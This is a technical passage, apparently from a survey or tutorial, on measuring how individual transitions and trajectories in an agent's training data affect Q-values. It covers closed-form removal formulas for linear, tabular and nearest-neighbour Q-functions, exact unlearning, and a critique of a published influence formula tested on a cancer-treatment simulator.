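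To explain one particular trained agent, a single pair of runs, with and without the transition, gives the exact replay effect if both reproduce the agent's original random choices. The result may still be fragile. If removing almost any transition changes the decision, the one we chose isn't special, so we should also remove some others for comparison. This comparison is more informative for a network than for a table, because all transitions affect the same weights in a network.

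Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, tested how often the effect of a single training example stands out from the noise caused by initial weights and minibatches. They studied supervised models, not Q-functions, and found that the noise often hid the effect. Few pairs of training and test examples showed a consistent effect, and they advise trusting attributions only for those pairs.

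*Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) considers how removing an example changes the distribution of models that random training runs can produce from a dataset. For a Q-function, we could report that the agent brakes in 90% of training runs that include a transition and in 60% of runs that leave it out. Removal may also change how much the runs differ from one another without changing their average, and an estimate of the average effect would miss that.

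### Removing groups of trajectories

Removing more experiences at a time can make retraining practical. Deshmukh and colleagues proposed this in *Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories* (2023) for offline agents, which learn from a fixed dataset they did not collect. Abdel Sadek, Nulli and colleagues (2024) repeated the work in *'Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories': A Reproducibility Study*.

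The method first uses a neural network to turn each trajectory (the recorded steps of an episode) into a vector. It then groups the vectors into clusters and, for each cluster, trains a new agent on the data with that cluster left out. To explain a decision, it identifies any clusters whose removal changes the action and chooses the one whose removal leaves the dataset as a whole most like the original. This took 10 retrained agents for 60 trajectories in a 7×7 grid world, and 8 for 717 trajectories of the Atari game Seaquest.

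Because these agents never collect their own data, the difference between replay and recollection does not arise.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues received the original code only for the grid world and wrote the rest themselves. They reproduced most of the original findings in the grid world. In one state, where the agent had moved right, removing the attributed cluster made all four directions equally good, although the trajectories plotted from that cluster were far from the state. In a larger grid with 300 trajectories, the average distance between a state and the trajectories attributed to it was usually more than six cells. These distances are consistent with how bootstrapping carries a change backwards through recorded transitions.

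Elsewhere the results were mixed. Deshmukh and colleagues claimed that removing a cluster lowers the estimated value of the starting state. The claim held in the grid world, Seaquest and Breakout, but not in HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, or in the game Q\*bert. Even in the grid world, the drop was at most 0.007, from 0.307, for nine of the ten clusters. The clusters matched recognizable kinds of behaviour, such as falling into lava, only in the grid world. Some of the Seaquest attributions also look doubtful. Removing three of the eight clusters changed no actions in the reported measurements, yet these clusters together received 35% of the attributions. That is hard to reconcile with the method unless the two figures come from different sets of states.

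We can also infer little about a cluster's members from the cluster's effect, because removal effects are not additive. Refitting the running example without t2 changes Q(A) by −0.811, and refitting it without t3 changes Q(A) by +4.167, for a sum of +3.356. Removing both leaves only t1 and lowers Q(A) to 0.045, a change of −0.788. The large increase from removing t3 alone depended on the reward in t2, which was still in the data.

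The same interaction can be a reason to remove experiences in groups. If an agent has crashed twice in the same way, deleting either crash alone may leave its decision unchanged, and we might wrongly conclude that neither matters. Deleting both would reveal their effect. Deshmukh and colleagues' method attributes each decision to a single cluster of experiences, so it can detect such cases only if both crashes are in the same cluster. Abdel Sadek and colleagues consider this one of the method's main limitations.

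### Learners designed for deletion

Another way to retrain less is to build the learner so that most deletions require no retraining, as Nguyen-Tang and Arora (2026) do in *Exact Unlearning in Reinforcement Learning*. Unlearning means removing the influence of particular data from a trained model, usually because someone has asked for their data to be deleted. In their setting, each episode belongs to one user and is removed as a whole.

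Their definition of exact unlearning requires the learner's output after a deletion to have the same probability distribution as if a dummy user had taken the deleted user's place from the start. The dummy user is chosen in advance and may do nothing. A deletion therefore replaces an episode rather than shortening the sequence. The definition does not require the learner to reproduce any particular run.

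The learner keeps running totals of how often it took each action in each state, where that led and how much reward it received. It adds random noise to these totals and computes its Q-values only from the noisy versions. To limit the noise, it stores the sums in a binary tree. The total for the first seven episodes, for example, combines the noisy sums for episodes 1–4, 5–6 and 7, so it contains three noise terms instead of seven.

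When a user asks for deletion, only the sums that include that user's episode change. Suppose one of them is a count of 100, the noise has a standard deviation of 50, and the noisy value is 120. Without the user, the true count is 99. A noisy value of 120 is 0.992 times as likely for a true count of 99 as for one of 100, so the learner keeps it with probability 0.992. Otherwise, the learner replaces 120 with 79, its mirror image about the midpoint between the two true counts, and relearns everything that came later. If it keeps all the noisy values, it has nothing to relearn, because the policies it used depended only on those values.

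The strength of the noise depends on a parameter ρ. A learner is ρ-stable if changing one user's data changes the probability of any outcome by at most ρ. Nguyen-Tang and Arora prove that their learner is ρ-stable and that, after T episodes, a deletion triggers retraining with probability at most ρ√(2 log₂ T). With a million episodes and ρ = 0.01, this bound is about 6%. They put the expected computation for a deletion at a fraction ρ√(ln T) of that for retraining from scratch, which is about 4% in the same example.

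The price is slower learning. Regret is the reward an agent loses, added up over all its episodes, compared with an agent that acts optimally throughout. For S states, A actions and episodes of H steps, the regret is at most of the order of

H²√(SAT) + H³S²A + H^2.5 S²A/ρ

apart from logarithmic factors. The last term is the cost of stability. Halving ρ halves the expected cost of a deletion and doubles this term. No ρ-stable learner can avoid a cost of this kind, since they also prove a lower bound that contains HSA/ρ. For long enough runs, ρ can shrink in proportion to 1/√T without making the order of the regret any worse.

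The noise can be very large. With a million ten-step episodes and ρ = 0.01, the formula gives each noise term a standard deviation of about 1,730 visits. The learner can use its estimates only for state-action pairs it has visited far more often than this. It also has to store the tree, whose size grows in proportion to the number of episodes.

When retraining does happen, it requires the responses that later users would have given to the learner's changed actions. A log contains only the responses they actually gave. The theory assumes that the learner can obtain the missing responses, so the result corresponds more to recollection than to fixed-log replay.

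None of this helps explain an ordinary agent that is already trained. For an agent trained in this way, we know in advance from stability that replacing any one user's data can change the probability that the agent prefers braking in a given state by at most ρ, or one percentage point in the example. The result also applies only to Q-functions stored as tables. For Q-functions that are linear in given features, Nguyen-Tang and Arora suggest that a learner could keep sums of products of the features instead of counts, but they leave this for future work.

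### Why approximate unlearning is not a reference

Neural networks have faster deletion methods, but we can't use them to find out what the network would have learned without the deleted data. Gong, Li and colleagues (2024) developed one for offline agents, *TRAJDELETER*, which takes about 1.5% as long as retraining. By their own test, it removes the influence of 94.8% of the targeted trajectories on average, and the resulting agents earned returns within about 2% of those of retrained agents.

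Gong and colleagues reason that an agent should do worse in situations it has forgotten, so their method first lowers the values of the agent's actions in states from the trajectories to be forgotten and raises them in the remaining states. It then trains the Q-function to stay close to the original one on the remaining data.

Actually removing an experience can raise values. Without the crash in episode 435, the driving agent valued driving straight more highly relative to braking, and without t3 the value of A in the running example rises from 0.833 to 5. A method that always lowers values in the forgotten states would get the sign wrong in such cases. The second phase causes another problem, because the original Q-function already reflects the forgotten trajectories, including their influence on other states. The first phase also continues to fit the Q-function to the full dataset, including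 the trajectories the method is supposed to remove.

Their test for successful forgetting does not check for any of this. It compares the agent's values along a forgotten trajectory with those of agents that did train on it, and counts the trajectory as forgotten if the values differ enough. Values that are wrong in a new way could pass as easily as a retrained agent's. Similar returns would not show that the values match a retrained agent's either, since agents with different Q-values can earn the same reward. Gong and colleagues themselves use retraining from scratch as the standard for judging unlearning methods.

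## Closed-form removal for linear Q-functions

When a Q-function is linear in fixed features, we can use a single fit to the whole buffer to compute exactly what refitting without any one transition would give. This holds for a fixed policy. In Q-learning, whose targets take a maximum over actions, it holds only if the removal leaves certain greedy actions unchanged.

A linear Q-function describes each state-action pair by a feature vector f, a list of D numbers such as the car's speed and its distance to the next junction. It multiplies each number by a learned weight from the vector w and adds the products, so Q(s, a) = fᵀw. A table is the special case in which each state-action pair has its own feature, which is 1 for that pair and 0 for all others. If the agent learned the features from the same buffer, as a neural network does, the formula below leaves out how removing an experience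 would change them.

### Fitting the weights

For transition i, let fᵢ be the features of its state and action. Let f′ᵢ be the features of the next state together with the action that the policy prescribes there, or a vector of zeros if the episode ended. At each pass, fitted Q-evaluation chooses the weights that come closest, in squared error, to the current targets rᵢ + γf′ᵢᵀw. Once the weights stop changing, they satisfy

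Σ fᵢ(rᵢ + γf′ᵢᵀw − fᵢᵀw) = 0

The bracket is the TD error of transition i. With uᵢ = fᵢ − γf′ᵢ, we can collect the terms that contain w and write

Mw = b, where M = Σ fᵢuᵢᵀ and b = Σ fᵢrᵢ

so w = M⁻¹b. Each fᵢuᵢᵀ is a D × D matrix whose entries are products of one number from fᵢ and one from uᵢ. Solving for w directly in this way is least-squares temporal difference learning, or LSTD.

These weights do not minimize the sum of squared TD errors. For the running example under the policy "always take A", LSTD gives Q(A) = 0.833, as before, while minimizing the squared TD errors gives 0.098. The minimization gives the wrong value because it also adjusts the targets to make the errors small. Gottesman and colleagues introduce their solution as a minimizer of this kind, but the formula they derive is the LSTD solution.

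### Removing one transition

Each transition contributes one term to M and one to b. Deleting transition j therefore gives

M₋ⱼ = M − fⱼuⱼᵀ and b₋ⱼ = b − fⱼrⱼ

The new weights satisfy M₋ⱼw₋ⱼ = b − fⱼrⱼ. For the old weights, M₋ⱼw = b − fⱼuⱼᵀw. Subtracting the second equation from the first,

M₋ⱼ(w₋ⱼ − w) = −fⱼ(rⱼ − uⱼᵀw) = −fⱼδⱼ

where δⱼ is the transition's TD error in the original fit. To solve this we need the inverse of M₋ⱼ. Since M₋ⱼ differs from M only by a product of two vectors, which is called a rank-one change, the Sherman-Morrison formula gives the new inverse in terms of the old one:

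M₋ⱼ⁻¹ = M⁻¹ + M⁻¹fⱼuⱼᵀM⁻¹ / (1 − hⱼ), with hⱼ = uⱼᵀM⁻¹fⱼ

Multiplying both sides by fⱼ gives M₋ⱼ⁻¹fⱼ = M⁻¹fⱼ / (1 − hⱼ). The removal effect on the weights is then

w₋ⱼ − w = −M⁻¹fⱼδⱼ / (1 − hⱼ)

To get the effect on a single Q-value, we multiply the change in the weights by the features of that state and action. For an action gap, we multiply it by the features of the chosen action minus those of the alternative.

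The number hⱼ is the transition's leverage, which measures how strongly the transition determines the fit at its own location. Refitting without the transition would change its TD error from δⱼ to δⱼ / (1 − hⱼ), a tenfold increase if the leverage is 0.9. A transition can therefore have a small TD error because it pulled the fit towards itself, so the TD error alone is a poor guide to a transition's importance.

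*Phenomenology of Double Descent in Finite-Width Neural Networks* (2022) proves a leave-one-out formula of the same form for ordinary regression. In that case, uⱼ equals fⱼ because the targets do not depend on the weights.

If hⱼ = 1, the formula divides by zero because the remaining data no longer determine all the weights. In the running example, this happens with t4, the only transition that recorded action B. Many programs avoid the problem by adding a small constant to the diagonal of M. The formula still holds because the constant is there both before and after the removal. Removing t4 then sets Q(B) to zero whatever t4's reward was, and this zero is as arbitrary as the initial value a table keeps for an action it has never updated.

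### First-order influence

Suppose we reduce the weight of transition j in the fit from 1 to 1 − ε instead of deleting it. The same derivation gives

w(ε) − w = −εM⁻¹fⱼδⱼ / (1 − εhⱼ)

and ε = 1 is full removal. First-order influence takes the slope of this expression at ε = 0 and assumes that it stays constant all the way to ε = 1. The estimate is −M⁻¹fⱼδⱼ, which is the exact effect without the division by 1 − hⱼ. Nickl, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *The Memory Perturbation Equation*, derive the same pair of formulas for ridge regression, which is ordinary regression with a penalty on large weights.

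The exact effect is 1/(1 − hⱼ) times the first-order estimate. At a leverage of 0.01, the exact effect is about 1% larger than the estimate, and at 0.5 it is twice as large.

In the running example, the features of action A are (1, 0) and those of B are (0, 1). Under the policy "always take A", t1 and t2 each contribute 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 to the entry of M for action A, and t3 contributes 1 because the episode ended. The entry is 1.2, and the corresponding entry of b is 1.

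| Transition | TD error | Leverage | First-order effect on Q(A) | Exact effect on Q(A) | Q(A) after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| t1 | −0.083 | 0.083 | +0.069 | +0.076 | 0.909 |
| t2 | +0.917 | 0.083 | −0.764 | −0.833 | 0 |
| t3 | −0.833 | 0.833 | +0.694 | +4.167 | 5 |

Refitting confirms the exact effects. Without t2, the two remaining transitions of A give Q(A) = [0.9 Q(A) + 0]/2, so Q(A) = 0. Without t3, refitting gives Q(A) = 5, as we found earlier.

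The first-order estimate is close for t2 but only a sixth of the true effect for t3. It therefore ranks t2 as the most influential transition, although t3's true effect is five times as large. Halving the weight of t3 raises Q(A) by only 0.595, and removing the other half raises it by a further 3.571. The slope at full weight doesn't reflect this larger second increase, because the loop still has an exit until t3's weight reaches zero.

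For a table, we can say what the leverage measures. Let n(x) be the expected discounted number of visits to the transition's own state-action pair, counting from a visit to that pair, and let n(x′) be the same number counting from the next pair. If the table has N(x) transitions for the pair, then

hⱼ = [n(x) − γn(x′)] / N(x)

In the fitted model the agent returns to s two times out of three, so n(x) = 1/(1 − 0.6) = 2.5. The agent never visits s again after t3, so the leverage of t3 is 2.5/3 = 0.833. t2 returns the agent to s, so its leverage is only (2.5 − 2.25)/3 = 0.083. Leverage is low for transitions that return to the state they started from and high for a rare transition that leaves it permanently.

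The leverages of the transitions in a fit add up to D, the number of weights. With 100 features and a million transitions, the average leverage is 0.0001, so the correction is negligible for most transitions. It matters for transitions with few others like them, such as the only recorded way out of a loop. We have to compute the leverages to identify these transitions.

### Leverages below 0 and above 1

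In ordinary regression, the leverages are the diagonal entries of a symmetric matrix, the hat matrix, and always lie between 0 and 1. In LSTD, the matrix M is not symmetric, because fᵢ and uᵢ differ, so the leverages can fall outside this range when several states share features. With a table and a fixed policy, they stay within it because n(x′) can never exceed n(x).

For example, suppose a Q-function has a single feature and the discount is 0.9. Transition p starts where the feature is 1, earns no reward and leads to a state where the feature is 2. Transition q starts in that state, earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode. Then M = 1 × (1 − 1.8) + 2 × 2 = 3.2 and b = 2, so w = 0.625. The leverage is −0.8/3.2 = −0.25 for p and 4/3.2 = 1.25 for q.

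First-order influence predicts that removing q will raise w by 0.156. The exact formula divides this by 1 − 1.25, which gives a change of −0.625, so w falls to 0. Refitting without q also gives w = 0, because the only remaining transition has zero reward. The first-order estimate has the wrong sign here, as it does whenever the leverage exceeds 1, because the divisor is then negative.

With only p in the data, each pass of fitted Q-evaluation multiplies w by 1.8, so the weight grows without limit unless it starts at zero. The formula gives the exact solution of the equations, which repeated fitting would never reach from a nonzero start.

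With any number of features, removing transition j multiplies the determinant of M by 1 − hⱼ. If repeated fitting converges on the full data, the determinant is positive, so removing a transition with leverage above 1 makes it negative. Repeated fitting on the remaining data then diverges from almost any starting weights, provided those data still give each regression a unique solution. A leverage below 1 does not guarantee convergence, so it's worth checking with a few passes of fitting after removing any transition that looks important.

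### Adding a transition

To add a transition, we add its terms to M and b instead of subtracting them. The derivation is otherwise the same and gives

w₊ⱼ − w = M⁻¹fⱼδⱼ / (1 + hⱼ)

where δⱼ and hⱼ come from the fit before the addition. Adding a second copy of t3 to the running example changes Q(A) by −0.379, to 0.455, whereas removing the first copy changes it by +4.167. First-order influence would give 0.694 for the size of both. When the leverage is between 0 and 1, the first-order estimate is too large for additions and too small for removals.

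We can also use the formula to find what new experience would change the agent's choice. Suppose the agent tried B once more and the episode ended. For this transition, the leverage is 1 and the TD error is r − 0.05, so Q(B) would rise by (r − 0.05)/2. To close the gap of 0.783, the reward would have to exceed 1.617.

An agent can also use the formula to learn. *Adaptive λ Least-Squares Temporal Difference Learning* (Mann, Penedones and colleagues, 2016) describes recursive LSTD, which updates the stored inverse each time a transition arrives. This method has to start from some invertible matrix, so its solution only approximates LSTD's.

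### The cost of testing every transition

Gottesman and colleagues derived an exact removal formula for linear fitted Q-evaluation, although their medical experiments used a nearest-neighbour Q-function. They apply two Sherman-Morrison updates, one to remove fⱼfⱼᵀ from M and one to add back γfⱼf′ⱼᵀ. Both terms have fⱼ on the left, so they combine into one rank-one change and a single update is enough.

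The single update is also safer. Suppose the data for an action consisted of ten transitions like t1, which all return to s. The entry of M would be 10 × 0.1 = 1, and the first of the two steps would reduce it to zero and fail, even though the nine remaining transitions determine the value. The single update would work because the leverage of each transition is only 0.1. The published version also multiplies the next-state features by γ twice, once in their definition and once in the matrix.

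They give a bound of O(ND³) operations for computing the effects of all N transitions, compared with O(ND²) for the original fit. The D³ comes from multiplying D × D matrices for each transition. We can avoid these products by first multiplying M⁻¹ by the vector fⱼ and then taking the products with uⱼ, which takes only O(D²) operations per transition. Testing every transition then takes O(ND²) operations, the same order as the fit. With 100 features, this is about a hundred times fewer operations than the bound suggests.

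Neither figure includes the work of listing each transition's effect on the Q-value of every other transition. There are N² such effects, and each takes about D operations. We rarely need them all. To explain one decision, let x be the difference between the features of the chosen action and those of the alternative, and compute the vector z = (M⁻¹)ᵀx once. The removal effect of transition j on the action gap is then

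−(zᵀfⱼ)δⱼ / (1 − hⱼ)

The TD errors and leverages do not depend on the decision, so we can store them. Ranking the buffer for another decision then takes O(D²) operations to compute z and O(D) for each transition.

### Removing whole trajectories

We can remove a group of transitions by applying the formula to each in turn, updating the inverse and the weights each time. Each removal's effect depends on the order, but the total effect does not. If we remove t2 first, Q(A) falls by 0.833 to 0, and removing t3 then changes nothing because its TD error is now zero. If we remove t3 first, Q(A) rises by 4.167 to 5, and removing t2 then lowers it by 5. In both orders Q(A) ends at 0, a total change of −0.833.

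A single formula covers the whole group. Let F be the matrix with the group's feature vectors as columns, δ the vector of its TD errors, and K the matrix whose entry in row k and column l is uₖᵀM⁻¹fₗ. The removal effect is

−M⁻¹F(I − K)⁻¹δ

where I is the identity matrix. The diagonal entries of K are the leverages. The other entries determine how much the removal of one transition changes the TD error of another, and if they are all zero, the separate effects simply add up.

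Mann and colleagues remove whole trajectories to choose a setting called λ. They fit state values for the policy that generated the data, not Q-values, but the algebra is the same. LSTD(λ) replaces the left-hand fᵢ in each term of M and b with a running sum of the features seen so far in the trajectory, with features from k steps earlier weighted by (λγ)ᵏ. With λ = 0 this is the method above, and with λ = 1 it becomes a regression on the returns the agent received.

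When λ is above zero, a transition's features also enter the terms of every later step in its trajectory, through a running sum. Deleting the transition is then no longer a rank-one change, and we would first have to decide whether to keep its features in the later sums. Deleting a whole trajectory avoids this question because the running sum restarts with each trajectory.

For each candidate value of λ, the method leaves out one trajectory at a time, predicts its returns from the rest and measures the squared error. Refitting each time would require n fits for n trajectories. With the Sherman-Morrison formula, removing a trajectory of H steps takes O(HD²) operations. Removing each of the n trajectories in turn takes O(D³ + nHD²), the same order as one fit. Mann and colleagues tested this on a five-state random walk, the tile game 2048 and the Mountain Car task, with 80 independent trials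 for each. In all three, it was about ten times as fast as refitting and chose values of λ with similar errors. Their pseudocode has a plus sign in the inverse update where their derivation correctly has a minus.

Deleting whole trajectories instead of single transitions has another advantage when the discount is 1. Without t3, the running example would then require Q(A) = Q(A) + 0.5, which has no solution. *Temporal difference learning adapts to incomplete coverage*, by Mou and Qian, studies undiscounted values in a table fitted to complete trajectories. Every state in such data has a recorded path to the end of an episode, so a solution always exists. Deleting a whole trajectory preserves this for the states still in the data, but deleting a single transition can remove a state's only path.

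Mou and Qian use exact formulas for removing a trajectory to prove that the estimated value of a well-visited state can be reliable even if the data barely cover most other states. Their proof bounds the combined leverage of all the trajectories. To calculate one trajectory's leverage on the estimated value, they take the expected number of visits to each state between the state of interest and the end of the episode, multiply it by the trajectory's share of the recorded visits to that state, and add up the products.

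Suppose the agent will visit a state three times on average, and one trajectory supplied 2 of the 10 recorded visits to that state. The state then adds 3 × 2/10 = 0.6 to the trajectory's leverage. The leverages of all trajectories add up to the expected number of steps to the end of the episode, however many trajectories there are, so few trajectories can have high leverage on any one value when episodes are short and there is a lot of data.

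### When the target takes a maximum

Q-learning targets use the best next action, and removing a transition can change which action is best. We can still apply the closed form by fixing the policy to the greedy actions of the trained Q-function. For a tabular Q-function, this gives exactly the same result as refitting with the maximum, provided the greedy action stays the same in the next state of every remaining transition. Changes to the greedy action in other states don't affect the result, because no target uses them.

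Removing t1 or t3 from the running example leaves A as the better action, and the closed-form effects of +0.076 and +4.167 match the earlier refits that used the maximum. Removing t2 lowers the closed-form Q(A) to 0, below B's 0.05, so B becomes the greedy action in s and the target of t1 should use Q(B). Refitting then gives Q(A) = 0.9 × 0.05/2 = 0.0225, so the true removal effect is −0.811, whereas the closed form gives −0.833. The closed form still correctly predicts that the agent will switch to B.

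For a tabular Q-function, the closed form may underestimate a Q-value but never overestimates it, because acting optimally from the next state onward is worth at least as much as following the old policy. The estimated action gap can be too large or too small, because the error may be larger for one action than for the other.

Comparing every action in every next state after each removal would take much longer than the removal itself. A faster test is often enough. For each next state and each alternative action, we divide the action gap by the length of the difference between the two feature vectors, and take the smallest result as the limit. If the change in w is shorter than this limit, no greedy next action can have changed. In the running example, the limit is 0.783/√2 = 0.554. Removing t1 changes w by 0.076, which passes the test. Removing t3 fails the test even though A remains the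 better action, so a failed test only means that we have to compare the actions directly.

If some greedy next actions have changed, we can correct the result with more rank-one updates. Replacing the next action in transition i adds γfᵢ(f′ᵢ,old − f′ᵢ,new)ᵀ to M. After t2 is removed, one such update for t1 changes Q(A) from 0 to 0.0225. We then check the greedy actions again and repeat until none changes. If more than about D transitions need correcting, solving the equations from scratch is faster.

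For a tabular Q-function, this procedure is policy iteration, and it always ends at the values that refitting with the maximum would give. With shared features, it may cycle between policies. The equations can also have several solutions, and even if the procedure converges to one, fitted Q-iteration might have reached another. The only way to check whether the two agree is to run fitted Q-iteration on the remaining data.

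## Removal in nearest-neighbour and kernel Q-functions

A nearest-neighbour Q-function values an action in a state by averaging the targets of stored transitions in which the agent took the same action in a similar state. It has no weights to fit. Removing a transition changes every average that contained it, and bootstrapping carries the change to other estimates. Gottesman and colleagues give a formula for the total effect. The formula is reliably exact only when no recorded path leads back to the neighbourhood of the removed transition, though they present it as exact.

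### Q-values as averages over neighbours

Two state-action pairs are neighbours if the distance between them is less than a chosen radius. Pairs with different actions are infinitely far apart, and every transition is its own neighbour. If the radius is so small that only identical pairs are neighbours, the Q-function is a table.

The method evaluates a fixed policy. For transition i, let qᵢ be the value of its state and action, and let q′ᵢ be the value of the next state and the action the policy prescribes there. The transition's target is yᵢ = rᵢ + γq′ᵢ. The value qᵢ is the unweighted average of the targets of the Nᵢ neighbours of the starting state-action pair, and q′ᵢ is the same average over the N′ᵢ neighbours of the next pair.

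Two N × N matrices hold these averages for a store of N transitions. Row i of M contains 1/Nᵢ in the column of each neighbour of the starting pair and zeros elsewhere, and row i of M′ does the same for the next pair with 1/N′ᵢ. (This M is unrelated to the matrix of the linear fit.) If the episode ended, or if no stored transition is near the next pair, the row of M′ is all zeros and q′ᵢ is zero. In matrix form,

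q = M(r + γq′) and q′ = M′(r + γq′)

Substituting the second equation into itself repeatedly, as fitted Q-evaluation does, gives

q = Φr, where Φ = M(I + γM′ + (γM′)² + …) = M(I − γM′)⁻¹

Each Q-value is therefore a weighted sum of the recorded rewards. The weights depend on which transitions are neighbours, not on the rewards. In the running example, under the policy "always take A", each of A's three transitions has weight 0.833 in Q(A), so Q(A) = 0.833 × (0 + 1 + 0) = 0.833.

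Removing a transition does not just subtract its term from this sum. The term for t3 is zero because its reward was zero, but removing t3 raises Q(A) by 4.167.

### The published influence formula

Removing transition j changes the Q-function in two ways. First, if j is a neighbour of transition i's starting pair, the average qᵢ loses one of its Nᵢ targets and changes by (qᵢ − yⱼ)/(Nᵢ − 1), so losing a target above the average lowers the value.

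The second route runs through transitions that lead to the neighbourhood of j. If j is a neighbour of transition k's next pair, q′ₖ changes by (q′ₖ − yⱼ)/(N′ₖ − 1). This has the same effect as changing the reward of k by γ times that amount, and Φᵢₖ gives the weight of that reward in qᵢ. Adding the two routes gives the formula of Gottesman and colleagues:

effect on qᵢ = (qᵢ − yⱼ)/(Nᵢ − 1) + Σₖ γΦᵢₖ(q′ₖ − yⱼ)/(N′ₖ − 1)

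The first term applies only if j is a neighbour of i's starting pair, and the sum covers every k whose next pair has j as a neighbour. Computing each effect takes only a few operations when few transitions lead to the neighbourhood of j. The formula weights all neighbours equally, but the method extends to kernels, which give closer neighbours more weight.

When j is the only neighbour of k's next pair, removing j drops q′ₖ from yⱼ to zero, so the term in the sum should be −γΦᵢₖyⱼ. The published term, +γΦᵢₖqⱼ, has the wrong sign. It also uses qⱼ, an average over all of j's neighbours, which can differ from j's own target, yⱼ.

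### Testing the claim of exactness

We can derive the correct formula from the equation for q′. Let M′₋ⱼ be M′ after the removal, with column j set to zero and the rest of each affected row rescaled to sum to one. Then q′₋ⱼ = M′₋ⱼ(r + γq′₋ⱼ). Subtracting the original equation gives

q′₋ⱼ − q′ = (M′₋ⱼ − M′)(r + γq′) + γM′₋ⱼ(q′₋ⱼ − q′)

and solving for the difference,

q′₋ⱼ − q′ = (I − γM′₋ⱼ)⁻¹(M′₋ⱼ − M′)(r + γq′)

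Entry k of (M′₋ⱼ − M′)(r + γq′) is (q′ₖ − yⱼ)/(N′ₖ − 1), the same local change as in the published formula. But the inverse that multiplies this vector contains M′₋ⱼ, because the local changes must propagate through the remaining data. The correct weights are therefore Φ₋ⱼ = M₋ⱼ(I − γM′₋ⱼ)⁻¹. The published formula uses Φ, which still includes the removed transition.

Removing t2 from the running example shows the difference. The target of t2 is 1.75, so the direct term is (0.833 − 1.75)/2 = −0.458. Both t1 and t2 lead back to s, and the published formula adds 0.9 × 0.833 × (−0.458) = −0.344 for each of them, for a total of −1.146. But removing t2 also removes its path back to s, and it raises the weight of t1 from 0.833 to 0.909. The correct sum therefore adds only t1's term, 0.9 × 0.909 × (−0.458) = −0.375, for a total of −0.833, which matches refitting.

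| Removed | Refit, same policy | Published formula | First-order influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| t1 | +0.076 | +0.104 | +0.069 |
| t2 | −0.833 | −1.146 | −0.764 |
| t3 | +4.167 | +1.042 | +0.694 |

The result for t2 would put Q(A) at −0.313, although no recorded reward is negative. For t3, the formula gives only a quarter of the true effect, because Φ still contains the loop exit that t3 provided. The formula also ranks t2 above t3, as first-order influence does.

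The published values are all 1.5 times the first-order ones. For a table, the ratio is always n/(n − 1), where n is the number of transitions recorded for the removed transition's state and action. The formula corrects for the smaller number of targets in the average but not for the changed paths. When each state-action pair has many transitions, the formula gives practically the same values as first-order influence.

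### When the formula is exact

The weights before and after the removal agree on every path that matters if no path starts from an average that contains j, follows the remaining transitions, and reaches another average that contains j. This holds, for example, in a task where each step takes the agent well away from where it was and the agent never returns.

This condition is sufficient but not always necessary. For a table, the formula is also exact when the removed transition is as likely to lead back to its own state-action pair as the average transition recorded for that pair, with later visits discounted. In a deterministic environment, all transitions from the same pair have the same next state, so the formula is exact even if that state leads back to the pair.

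The paper states only one condition, which it uses to drop the number of passes from the notation. Trajectories must end in places with no neighbours or in a final state, and the number of passes must exceed the length of the longest trajectory. The running example meets this condition if t1, t2 and t3 form one three-step episode and we make four passes. Q(A) is then 0.725, well short of 0.833, and the influence formula is still wrong. The paper's appendix proves the matrix solution and the operation counts, but not the influence formula.

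The formula can fail even without loops. Suppose a transition leads to a place with two neighbours, a and j. Transition a earns nothing and takes a short step to a second place, whose neighbours are j and m. Transition j earns 1, m earns nothing, and both end their episodes. Without discounting, the first place has a value of 0.75, and removing j lowers it to zero. The published formula gives a drop of only 0.5 because it does not account for a's share of the first average rising from one half to one while a's own value falls.

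Short steps of this kind are common in records of slowly changing systems, where a state often resembles the one before it. It is safer to use the formula to shortlist transitions and then refit without each of them. Each refit starts from the old values and repeats q′ ← M′₋ⱼ(r + γq′) until they settle. The shortlist can still miss a transition like t3. Removing a transition changes only the rows of M′ for each k in the sum, so we can get an exact result for every transition from the stored inverse (I − γM′)⁻¹ by solving a small system with one equation per changed row.

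For Q-learning, as in the linear case, we would fix the policy to the trained agent's greedy actions and check whether removing the experience changes any of them.

### Few neighbours and a path to reward

Gottesman and colleagues first demonstrated the method on simulated movement in a plane. The agent starts at the origin and takes noisy diagonal steps of length 1, and the reward is highest along its approximate path. They deleted most of the transitions in two regions and compared the influences there with those in a region with dense data. They repeated this 200 times with new data.

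In one of the thinned regions, the remaining transitions had much higher influence than those in the dense region. In the other, the transitions had just as few close neighbours, but their influence was extremely low because they led to no reward. A rare transition therefore has high influence only if the policy passes through it on the way to rewards that differ from what the other data predict.

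### Checking a treatment policy in a cancer simulator

The method is mainly used for off-policy evaluation, which estimates how well a policy would do from data gathered under a different one. Hospitals can rarely test a learned treatment policy on patients. *Beyond Prediction* (2025), a review of reinforcement learning in healthcare, gives this as the reason researchers rely on historical records, and finds that their evaluation methods remain largely inconsistent. Fitted Q-evaluation is still used for off-policy evaluation, for example as one of four estimators in *Removing Temporal Note Redundancy Improves Multimodal Reinforcement Learning for Medicine* (2026).

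Gottesman and colleagues flag a transition if removing it changes the policy's estimated return by more than 5% in either direction. This change in the estimate is the transition's total influence.

They tested this on a simulator of tumour growth in which each step is a month and the action is whether to give chemotherapy. The policy under evaluation treats the patient for 15 months and then stops until month 30. The data came from a policy that usually did the same but sometimes acted at random.

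| Case | Error of the estimate | Flagged transitions | Proposed conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plenty of data | under 1% | none | the estimate seems reliable |
| Less data | 38% | a sequence that stops at a dead end | the data cannot evaluate the policy |
| Mildly random tumour growth | 8% | several, close to the expected course | an expert could confirm them |
| More random tumour growth | 23% | outliers that leave the expected course | an expert would reject the estimate |

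A dead end is a transition whose next state has no neighbours with the action the policy prescribes. The estimate gives this next state a value of zero because there are no data, so the program can reject the evaluation without asking an expert. When several transitions in a row are influential because they all lead to the same reward, the program shows the expert only one of them, because removing any one has the same effect as removing the whole sequence.

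The proposed conclusion fits the error in all four cases, but each is a single example. In the last two, the expert judgments are Gottesman and colleagues' account of what a clinician would say. None of the cases has a large error and no flagged transitions, which would be the most dangerous outcome in practice. This can happen when two similar records share the same mistake, as with the repeated crashes discussed earlier. Gottesman and colleagues also caution that an evaluation can fail in many ways that influence does not reveal.

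They also computed the influence of whole trajectories on three estimators based on importance sampling, which reweights the recorded returns by how likely the policy was to take the recorded actions. For the simplest of these, removing trajectory j from n trajectories changes the estimate v by (v − wⱼgⱼ)/(n − 1), where wⱼ is the trajectory's weight and gⱼ is its return. On the same cancer data, the five most influential trajectories were different for each estimator. A record's influence therefore depends on both the data and the estimator, so a study that reports four estimators would need four influence analyses.

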